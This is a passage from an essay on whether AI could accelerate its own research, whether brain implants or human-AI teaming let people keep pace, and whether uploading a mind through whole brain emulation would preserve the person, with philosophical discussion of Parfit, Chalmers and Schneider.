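AI could make research much faster even if the feedback never became strong enough to sustain itself. In the growth equation, a general increase in researchers' productivity raises *k*, the overall pace, and can leave Ord's exponent *r* unchanged.

Suppose *r* is 0.8, too low for exponential growth, and *k* is 0.5 a year. Capability starts at 1 and reaches about 1.6 after a year. If AI makes every part of research ten times faster, *k* becomes 5 and capability reaches 32 after a year, which would have taken a decade at the old pace. Growth then slows, with capability rising about 7.6-fold in the second year and 4.2-fold in the third. This is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, though the difference might matter little to people living through the first year.

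Speeding up every part of research tenfold is a strong assumption. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work tenfold and leaves the rest alone, research overall becomes only about five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It has automated some of the review, and further gains will depend on whether AI can take over the parts that remain slow.

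Ord describes how a longer acceleration might go. AI first shortens each round of improvement, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the one human researchers achieved. Eventually the improvements run out and capability levels off. The equations don't determine whether that level is close to human ability or far above it.

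Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI will do most of the work while people continue to set directions and judge results. It thinks full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without people, is possible but not inevitable. Even if that happens, it expects slow processes such as drug trials and elections to hold back changes outside the laboratory. People can also interrupt the process, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026.

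## Merging with machines through devices and brain implants

If AI improves as fast as Good expected, merging with it might seem the only way for people to keep up. Some uses of a machine, such as splitting a bill with a calculator, don't count as merging with it. Someone who can't find her way around her own city without a phone relies on it for part of her thinking. A patient with electrodes in his brain has a direct link to a computer, though he may use it only to move a cursor. A closer physical link therefore doesn't always make a closer merger, because the phone's owner may rely on it for far more of her thinking than the patient does on his implant.

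### Whether a device can be part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. Tetris players often rotate a falling block on the screen to see where it fits, which takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with about a second to rotate it in their heads. If a brain implant rotated the block, we would probably count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the screen differently just because it is outside the skull.

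Their main example compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They gave four reasons why it qualifies:

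- Otto always has the notebook with him and regularly consults it.
- He can find the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He accepted the information at some point in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

They were less sure that the fourth was necessary.

The standard objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but the room doesn't bend. Similarly, the notebook may constantly affect Otto's thinking without being part of it. Clark replies that he never claimed connection was enough, and that the notebook must also play the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga. The dispute is partly about where to draw the boundary of a mind, and Otto can use the notebook to find the museum whichever side is right.

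A phone's address book meets all four conditions fairly well. An AI assistant meets the last two less well. Models still make mistakes, so a careful user checks their answers instead of trusting them automatically. She also can't have accepted in the past an answer that the model has just produced. The company can also replace the model overnight, whereas Otto's notebook doesn't change on its own. An assistant that stores its owner's notes comes closer to meeting the conditions. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI.

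Clark develops this in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He cites a study that found professional Go players made more original moves after AI had surpassed them. But people can also lose abilities they hand over to devices. New Scientist describes research in which museum visitors seemed to rely on their phones to remember the objects they photographed. It also reports that Clark worries about what happens when an online service fails.

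Generative AI also differs from a notebook because it supplies material while its user is still deciding what she wants. For example, a writer may start a sentence and accept an ending from the model that she wouldn't have thought of. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title term for this process, which it places halfway between intention and extension, and warns that creative ability may atrophy. If such a system is part of the writer's mind, some of its developers' choices are too.

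### How an implant works

Most current implants are for people who are paralysed or can't speak. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, usually still fire. Electrodes near those neurons pick up the small voltage spikes this produces. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the cortex, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

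A program called a decoder then turns the spikes into a command. In the simplest kind, the speed of the cursor in one direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates:

$$v = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_nr_n$$

Here each *r* is the firing rate of one neuron and each *w* is the weight the decoder gives it. The program finds the weights by learning which firing patterns go with which direction as the user tries to move the cursor towards known targets. Speech implants work similarly. When the user tries to speak, the decoder estimates which sounds they are attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words.

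Researchers measure the result in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies that people process information at a constant rate. Fitts then applied the idea to movement. In his measure, reaching a target of width *W* at distance *D* takes log<sub>2</sub>(2*D*/*W*) bits. Reaching a button 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away takes 4 bits, so someone who does it in 0.8 seconds transmits 5 bits a second.

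Implant researchers often use a grid instead, where the user has to click on whichever square lights up. A common formula is:

$$\text{bits per second} = \log_2(N-1) \times \frac{\text{correct clicks} - \text{wrong clicks}}{\text{seconds}}$$

With *N* = 900 squares, each click is worth about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 72 correct clicks and 3 wrong ones in a minute scores about 11.3 bits a second.

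### What implants have achieved

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, up from the 12 it reported the previous September, according to Reuters. The company says none has had a serious adverse event caused by the device. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements updated on October 30, says no health authority has approved the device. Threads in the first patient's brain pulled back, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only about 10% to 15% of his electrodes worked. Neuralink says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants after it made changes.

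In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits a second for cursor control, up from its previous record of 10.39, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat (2026). It said the new score is higher than most able-bodied people's, but nobody has checked this independently. Neuralink puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 bits a second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 on different tasks, so the scores can't be compared directly.

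The same post reports that some users now spend less time recalibrating their decoders, a less spectacular result that may matter more to patients. Users have to recalibrate because brain signals drift from day to day. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find stable patterns in these signals, and the company says calibration fell from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week for some users. CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration.

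The best-established speech results come from university teams that published in peer-reviewed journals. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about 24% of words wrong when using a 125,000-word vocabulary. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease could communicate at roughly 32 words a minute with 2.5% of words wrong. The Russian report *«Телепатия»* (2026) relays Neuralink's October 2026 claim that one participant reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors after a week. That would be the fastest of the three, though still about half the speed of normal conversation. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the claim has no scientific or regulatory certification.

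Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The company said in 2024 that the device had caused no deaths or lasting disability among the six patients in its American trial during the first year. But the electrodes sit further from the neurons than electrodes inserted into the brain, so they pick up less detail, and users mostly choose items from a menu.

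Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's device, over 20 times Neuralink's first reported rate. But Paradromics got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and decoding those sounds from the animals' brain activity. The test shows that the device can record a lot of information, but it doesn't show that a person could express anything at that speed.

Merge Labs, which Altman helped found, is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding, with OpenAI as the largest investor. It wants to use molecules that interact with neurons and ultrasound that reaches deep into the brain, instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. It announced no results in people at the time.

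### Writing to the brain, and Kurzweil's nanorobots

All of these results involve reading from the brain. An implant that gave people new knowledge or faster reasoning would also have to write to it, by stimulating neurons in a pattern the brain can use.

Implants that send signals into the nervous system work best where signals from the senses normally enter it. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into pulses on the hearing nerve. In a trial published in October 2025, sight clearly improved in 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with a small chip under the retina. Implants that stimulate the cortex directly are less advanced. A paralysed man who controlled a robot arm through an implant completed standard grasping tests in about half the time when electrodes also gave him a sense of touch. Neuralink's Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual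 cortex, was still awaiting approval in January 2026, and Musk expected low resolution at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

Skills would be much harder to write into the brain than sensations. In the preprint *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) gives the example of copying brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes, all of which developed together through practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to write.

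Kurzweil expects robots the size of blood cells to both record from neurons and stimulate them in the 2030s. They would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, its folded outer layer, to computers in the cloud. Two results from 2025, both in mice, come closest to this. Researchers at MIT attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the bloodstream. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where light from outside the skull powered them to stimulate nearby neurons, but the devices did not record neural activity. A team at Cornell implanted a wireless sensor in the brain that recorded neural activity for more than a year. It did not stimulate neurons, and at about 70 micrometres wide it was too large to pass through a capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide.

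Kurzweil's link would also need far more devices than current implants have electrodes. Suppose it needed one device for every thousand of the neocortex's 16 billion neurons. That is 16 million devices, about 16,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, a 16,000-fold increase, or about 14 doublings, would take about a century. A new technology could beat the trend, but it would have to be far faster to be ready for people in the 2030s.

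### Ten bits a second

Musk argues that people need implants because they have a "bandwidth problem" in which fingers and speech are too slow to keep up with AI. *Brain Computer Symbiosis* compares a person and a computer to a factory, where the slowest operation limits total output. Musk's conclusion follows only if the slowest operation is getting thoughts out of the head.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that it is the thinking itself. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information, so with five letters to a word:

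$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Tasks that barely depend on fast movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. Players spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but turning should take much longer if they were limited by hand speed.

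| Activity or device | Bits per second | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | A world record |
| Typing English | 10 | An expert, allowing for predictable letters |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Average rate, allowing for less of the context |
| Implant cursor, Stanford (2017) | 3.7 | The best of three patients |
| Implant cursor, Neuralink (2026) | 11.32 | Company's record on its own test |
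| Implant speech, Neuralink (2026) | About 6 | 75 words a minute, converted by the typing formula |
| Paradromics device | Over 200 | Sounds that sheep heard |

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

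The figure for speech shows that the estimate is rough. A limit of 40 instead of 10 would allow a useful gain, but not the changes of several orders of magnitude that Musk predicted in 2024. The measurements also exclude the unconscious signals we use to stand and walk. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, told Zimmer (2024) that counting these would give a far higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". An implant that read those signals might control an exoskeleton well, but it wouldn't help anyone reason faster.

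Jiang raises an objection that helps Musk's case more. All of these measurements are of people communicating through their natural bodies, so a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain that no typing test would reveal. But even if an implant could read it, the user would still have to decide which thoughts to express. This problem has already appeared in the laboratory. In 2025 Stanford researchers decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and found that an implant could also pick up private inner speech. They tested a safeguard that unlocked the decoder only when the user thought of a password, but every check of this kind slows communication.

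Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, a company that sells brain implants, also disputes what follows from the estimate. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says that a slow output can still require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. He adds that people want rich experience as well as efficient commands. Someone playing basketball may make only a few simple decisions a minute, but few players would be content to tell a robot "left" and let it shoot. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that implants would let people keep pace with AI.

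Neuralink's records will help test Zheng and Meister's estimate. On October 30, 2026, Musk predicted that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". The estimate would be badly wrong if a user deliberately selected targets at 100 bits a second. The best rates of cursor control have risen about threefold since 2017, to roughly the level that Zheng and Meister expect of a healthy hand.

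Even a tenfold gain in communication speed might not be enough to keep up with AI. Suppose an AI model writes 100 tokens a second, or about 4,500 words a minute. A person communicating ten times as fast as a good speaker would produce about 1,600 words a minute. A company can also run thousands of copies of the model at once.

### What the human adds

Merging might still help if a person and a machine together did better than the machine alone. Chess once seemed to show this. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which positions to examine and when to trust each program.

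That advantage has largely disappeared as programs have improved. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and think for days, but nearly every game at the top level is now a draw. This may be partly because perfect play leads to a draw, leaving little for people to add. Other kinds of work have more room for improvement, so chess may be too pessimistic a guide to them.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and adding people produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

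In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. The people who knew more about birds were probably better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

A person can improve the results of a machine that is more accurate overall, but only if she knows when to overrule it. Suppose a doctor overrules an AI model on 20% of cases, and the model would have been right on 70% of those. If the doctor is right on only 60% of them, their combined accuracy is two percentage points lower than the model's alone. If she is right on 80%, it is two points higher.

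Doctors may not yet be good at deciding when to trust AI. In a randomised trial published in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. But a 2025 study of more than 2,000 cases used a formula to combine diagnoses from doctors and several AI models, so nobody had to decide when to trust the AI. The combined diagnoses beat those of either group alone, because doctors and AI models tended to make different mistakes.

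Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of gains in creative tasks such as writing, though only about a tenth of their results came from such tasks. All of this evidence involves people using screens, and mostly much weaker AI than the models of 2026. An implant might make cooperation quicker, but it wouldn't by itself help the user spot the machine's wrong answers. As AI surpasses people at more tasks, there will be more tasks where adding a person tends to make the results worse.

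A defender of merging can reply that the human supplies goals, not skill. Someone who commissions a house doesn't need to be as skilled as the architect, because the house is for her. This is a good reason to keep people involved, since a machine's superior ability doesn't settle what anyone should want. But it's a weak argument for implants, because stating a goal takes very few bits. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a helpful robot with a few spoken words.

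It also describes two thinkers, one of whom, the client, gives instructions to the other. The client has to understand the options well enough to choose between them and check that she got what she asked for. If an AI system makes thousands of decisions an hour, she can review only a few, and if it also suggests what she should want, her goals may gradually stop being her own. A device that could write to her brain would make her goals easier to change. To follow every decision at the machine's speed, she would have to replace her brain, the slow part of the partnership, and uploading is the most complete way to do that.

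## Copying a mind into a computer

To upload a person, engineers would have to build a computer model that behaves as the person's brain did, which researchers call a whole brain emulation. The person would also have to survive the change, rather than die and leave behind a machine with the same memories. Neuroscientists have made progress towards emulation, but experiments may never show whether the person survived, because a perfect copy would sincerely claim to be the original either way.

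### Scan, interpret, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the job into three steps:

1. Scan the brain. With present methods, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice under a microscope, which destroys it.
2. Turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each part responds to its inputs.
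3. Run the model. A computer updates every part from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

The plan assumes that the brain's details stop mattering below some level, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A laptop can run games written for an old console by copying the console's logic, without simulating the electrons in its chips. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop thought a model would need to include at least every neuron's firing, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells.

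An emulation must also produce its results through the same causes as the original. A weather forecast may get next week's temperature right using rough approximations, but Sandberg and Bostrom would call that a simulation, because it mimics the result without copying the causes.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In October 2024 a research consortium called FlyWire published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a working model using one simple equation for every neuron:

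$$20\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -52 - v + g$$

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *t* is time in milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts. If it rises above −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each incoming signal raises or lowers *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. Real neurons vary far more than this. Still, the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

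In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of this model controlling a virtual fly as it walked, groomed and fed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's head, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" and claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. He also admitted that the fly couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body.

The brain model did less than the video suggested. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and let the activity spread through the network for 15 milliseconds. It then read a few hand-picked neurons as commands such as "turn left" or "groom". A separate body model, which already contained routines for walking and grooming, carried out these commands. Eon's model left out the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons coordinate the legs in a living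 fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) would have produced much the same video.

People who want brain emulation to succeed were just as critical. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a capable body model can turn almost any signal into a convincing step, which hides the brain model's errors. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by making a virtual fly body walk using a worm's wiring diagram and a network trained to translate between the two. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, conceded that its fly was "not a full blown copy".

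A preprint from October 2026 compared a fly's real wiring with a shuffled version, which Eon's video didn't do, and found that the real wiring made a large difference. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled a different fly, whose map includes the nerve cord and has 172,433 neurons in all, and didn't train any part of the model. Their virtual fly found 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, it found only 18%.

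But two hand-written rules linked the network to the body, and one of them steered the fly by comparing the smell on its left and right. The network mainly supplied this rule with a value for how attractive the smell was. When Minnick and colleagues removed the part of the brain that judges odours, the fly found nothing. When they then set the attractiveness by hand, it again found every source in the test arena. So the connectome determined whether the fly approached a smell, and the programmers' rule determined which way it turned. This is good evidence that wiring carries information about behaviour, but the model is still far from an emulated fly.

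### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The same experiments show that the connectome lacks electrical connections between neurons. In a living fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump partly through these connections. In the model, its signal never reached the neuron that controls the jumping muscle until Minnick and colleagues added a link by hand.

The map also doesn't reliably show whether a neuron excites or quietens its neighbours, so researchers predict this from the images. The prediction was wrong for a pair of cells that normally limit how many neurons respond to a smell. Partly for that reason, each odour activated 68% of the neurons in the fly's odour-memory centre in the model, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. Most of the excess came from another group of connections, which were far too strong in the model. Reducing them to 15% of their assumed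 strength brought the response close to normal. Minnick and colleagues knew how much to reduce them because other scientists had recorded brain activity in living flies, but nobody has comparable recordings for most of a human brain.

A static map also leaves out the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the rules for how experience strengthens or weakens connections. Without those rules, an upload might remember its childhood but be unable to learn the names of people it met after being uploaded.

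Recording a living brain's activity could fill many of these gaps, but it is harder than mapping a dead brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in a roundworm. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons, just over 1% of the total.

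The best attempt to combine a map with recordings in a mammal appeared in 2025. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre. That volume contained roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People had checked the computer's tracing for only a small fraction of the neurons.

### The distance to a human brain

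| Brain | Neurons | Share mapped down to the synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% |

A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's brain. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of the human brain, which has a volume of up to 1.5 million cubic millimetres. They identified roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece, of which they had fully checked only 104.

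The images alone would be enormous. Suppose each byte records a cube 10 nanometres across, which is small enough to show synapses. A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> such cubes, so a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres needs:

$$(1.4 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{15} = 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes}$$

That is 1.4 zettabytes, or 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a range of 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, and the full version gives twice that. Compression could reduce the total greatly.

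Money is a more serious obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by one of those colleagues, estimates that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion, and probably more because human neurons are larger and harder to trace. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at more than $7 billion. The newer, lower estimate depends heavily on methods that nobody has yet used on that scale.

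Running the model looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-sized network of simple neurons needs about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. That is 500 times Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing speed, but the largest AI data centres have enough chips. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough is harder. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model's builders used data from many animals, so it wasn't a copy of any particular mouse.

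A large enough computer can run a brain-sized network long before anyone can measure a brain in enough detail to copy it. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which concludes that copying a particular brain is limited more by measurement than by computing. Some projects avoid the problem by measuring much less. In November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model could be useful for research, but the scans can't show individual neurons, so it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

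Forecasts for a human emulation mostly range from decades to centuries. The Asimov Press essay calls one "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar forecast. The two aren't independent, because an Allen Institute scientist also worked on the 2025 report. Chalmers allowed that it could take centuries and was "a little skeptical" of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that decades might be enough. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

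Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of the worm's behaviour. Uploading a human mind by 2045, when Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines, therefore looks unlikely unless AI speeds up neuroscience enormously. If it does, AI would probably have surpassed people before anyone could upload to keep up with it.

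### Four ways to copy Anna

Suppose the technology eventually works. Whether it saves anyone's life depends on what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one. Imagine that Anna is considering four procedures:

- Destructive scanning. Technicians slice up her brain and run a model of it.
- A copy made while she lives. A harmless scanner reads her brain, and the model wakes up while she is still sitting in the chair.
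- Neuron-by-neuron replacement. Over several years, surgeons swap each of her neurons for a tiny device that does the same job, and she stays awake throughout.
- A replica built from records. After her death, a company trains an AI model on her letters, messages and videos.

Philosophers who hold bodily views say that Anna is a particular living thing, or at least a particular brain. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal. Psychological views go back to John Locke, who imagined in the 1690s that a prince's mind, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body. Locke thought the resulting person would be the prince, and his modern followers hold that Anna survives wherever her memories, character and intentions continue. Others, such as Richard Swinburne, think identity depends on a soul rather than on the body or psychology.

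| Procedure | Bodily view | Psychological view | Soul view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scanning | Anna dies | Anna survives | Depends on where her soul goes |
| Copy made while she lives | Anna stays in the chair | Unclear, because two people continue her psychology | Anna probably stays in the chair |
| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Disputed | Anna survives | Depends on whether her soul stays |
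| Replica built from records | Anna is dead | Anna is dead, unless the records capture far more of her than seems possible | No reason to expect her soul to return |

Gradual replacement is a hard case for the bodily view because living bodies also replace their own material. Anna's brain has exchanged most of its atoms since she was a child, and nobody thinks she died. But her cells did this themselves by turning food into living tissue. A manufactured device doesn't take part in that process, so someone who thinks Anna is an animal can reasonably say that the animal shrinks as devices replace more of her brain.

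Kurzweil has already made a simple replica of his father, Fredric, who died in 1970. He kept Fredric's papers, and with his daughter Amy he used them to build a chatbot that answers questions in Fredric's own written words. A better version might use a language model. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the author's style and opinions. If it were asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

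A rough calculation shows how much the records leave out. If Anna writes ten million words in her life, at about five bits of information each, they contain 50 million bits. Her brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections, so even at one bit each it would hold two million times as much. Much of that is common to all human brains, and an AI model could fill gaps with what it learned from other people. The replica might therefore fool her friends, but it would rely partly on guesses rather than her memories.

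### Parfit on why identity may not matter

On the psychological view, the copy made while Anna is alive creates a puzzle, because both the woman in the chair and the model remember her childhood. If both were Anna, they would be the same person, yet they are in different places and will soon know different things. Many philosophers therefore say that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Anna would then survive destructive scanning if technicians ran one model, but not if someone secretly ran a second in another building, which is a strange thing for her survival to depend on.

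Derek Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, whether or not that person is you. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a new body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted as surviving, and it would be odd if the success of the other transplant meant that he died. But he can't be both patients, so he concluded that what matters is the psychological connections, which more than one person can have, rather than identity.

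On this view, destructive scanning is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the model isn't strictly Anna. Parfit accepted that the same would be true if the scanner left Anna alive but damaged her heart, so that she would die within days while the model lived on. Most people who learned they were in her position would still be terrified, and Parfit admitted that he would find his own view hard to believe.

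That reaction could be just a habit, since our ancestors never encountered copies of themselves. It could also be evidence that Anna cares about something besides psychology, such as whether she will be the one who has the later experiences. Parfit denied that there is any such fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. His case is strong if people consist only of brains, bodies and experiences, but anyone who believes in souls will reject that premise.

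### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

In his 2010 article, Chalmers gave an argument for surviving an upload that doesn't require giving up on identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job:

1. Each month, he is the same person as the month before.
2. If so, he is the same person after 100 months as he was at the start.
3. Therefore he survives the whole replacement.

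The second step is hard to deny, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. An opponent therefore has to reject the first step. They could argue that the man ceases to exist in some particular month, even though he keeps talking to the surgeon and notices nothing. Or they could argue that survival comes in degrees, so that each operation removes a little of him. The second reply is more plausible and fits the bodily view well.

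Chalmers then imagines a faster process. If replacement over 100 months preserves the man, it's hard to see why replacement over 100 minutes wouldn't, and very fast replacement begins to resemble destructive scanning. But he also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. A copy made while the man is alive isn't him, and killing the original afterwards can't turn the copy into him. Destructive scanning does both at once, so the man doesn't survive it. The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers doesn't claim to know which one fails, but he considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload.

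A puzzle from Thomas Hobbes makes gradual replacement look less safe. He imagined someone replacing a ship's planks one by one, keeping the old planks, and then reassembling them into a ship. If surgeons kept each of Anna's neurons alive and later put them back together, a woman made entirely of Anna's own cells would wake up and claim to be her. The problem of two Annas would then return, even without a scan.

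Kurzweil noticed the same conflict. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that a copy of him would be someone else, yet he expected to survive having his brain gradually replaced, even though the result might be identical to the copy.

### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that uploading may be death. She criticizes patternism, her term for the view that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable machine. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition pays for an upload. The artificial version leaves delighted, but the man is still in his old body with the same condition.

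Schneider argues that ordinary objects, including people, follow a continuous path through space. A table doesn't vanish from one room and appear in another. An upload sends information about the brain to the computer but doesn't move the brain itself, so she concludes that the pattern on the computer belongs to a new individual. She also thinks it's a mistake to call the mind a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while Anna is a particular thing that can fall and get hurt.

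A patternist can reply that some things survive copying. If a novelist emails her manuscript and her laptop then burns, the novel is safe. But Anna cares a great deal whether she is the one who wakes up, in a way that nobody cares which copy of a file survives. Parfit has a stronger reply, since he could grant that the upload is a different individual and still deny that Anna has lost anything important. Schneider's argument is therefore the best reason to doubt that a scanned person survives, but it doesn't settle how bad it would be not to survive. She advises humility about the metaphysics, which for most people would be a good reason to refuse an irreversible scan.

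### Whether the copy would feel anything

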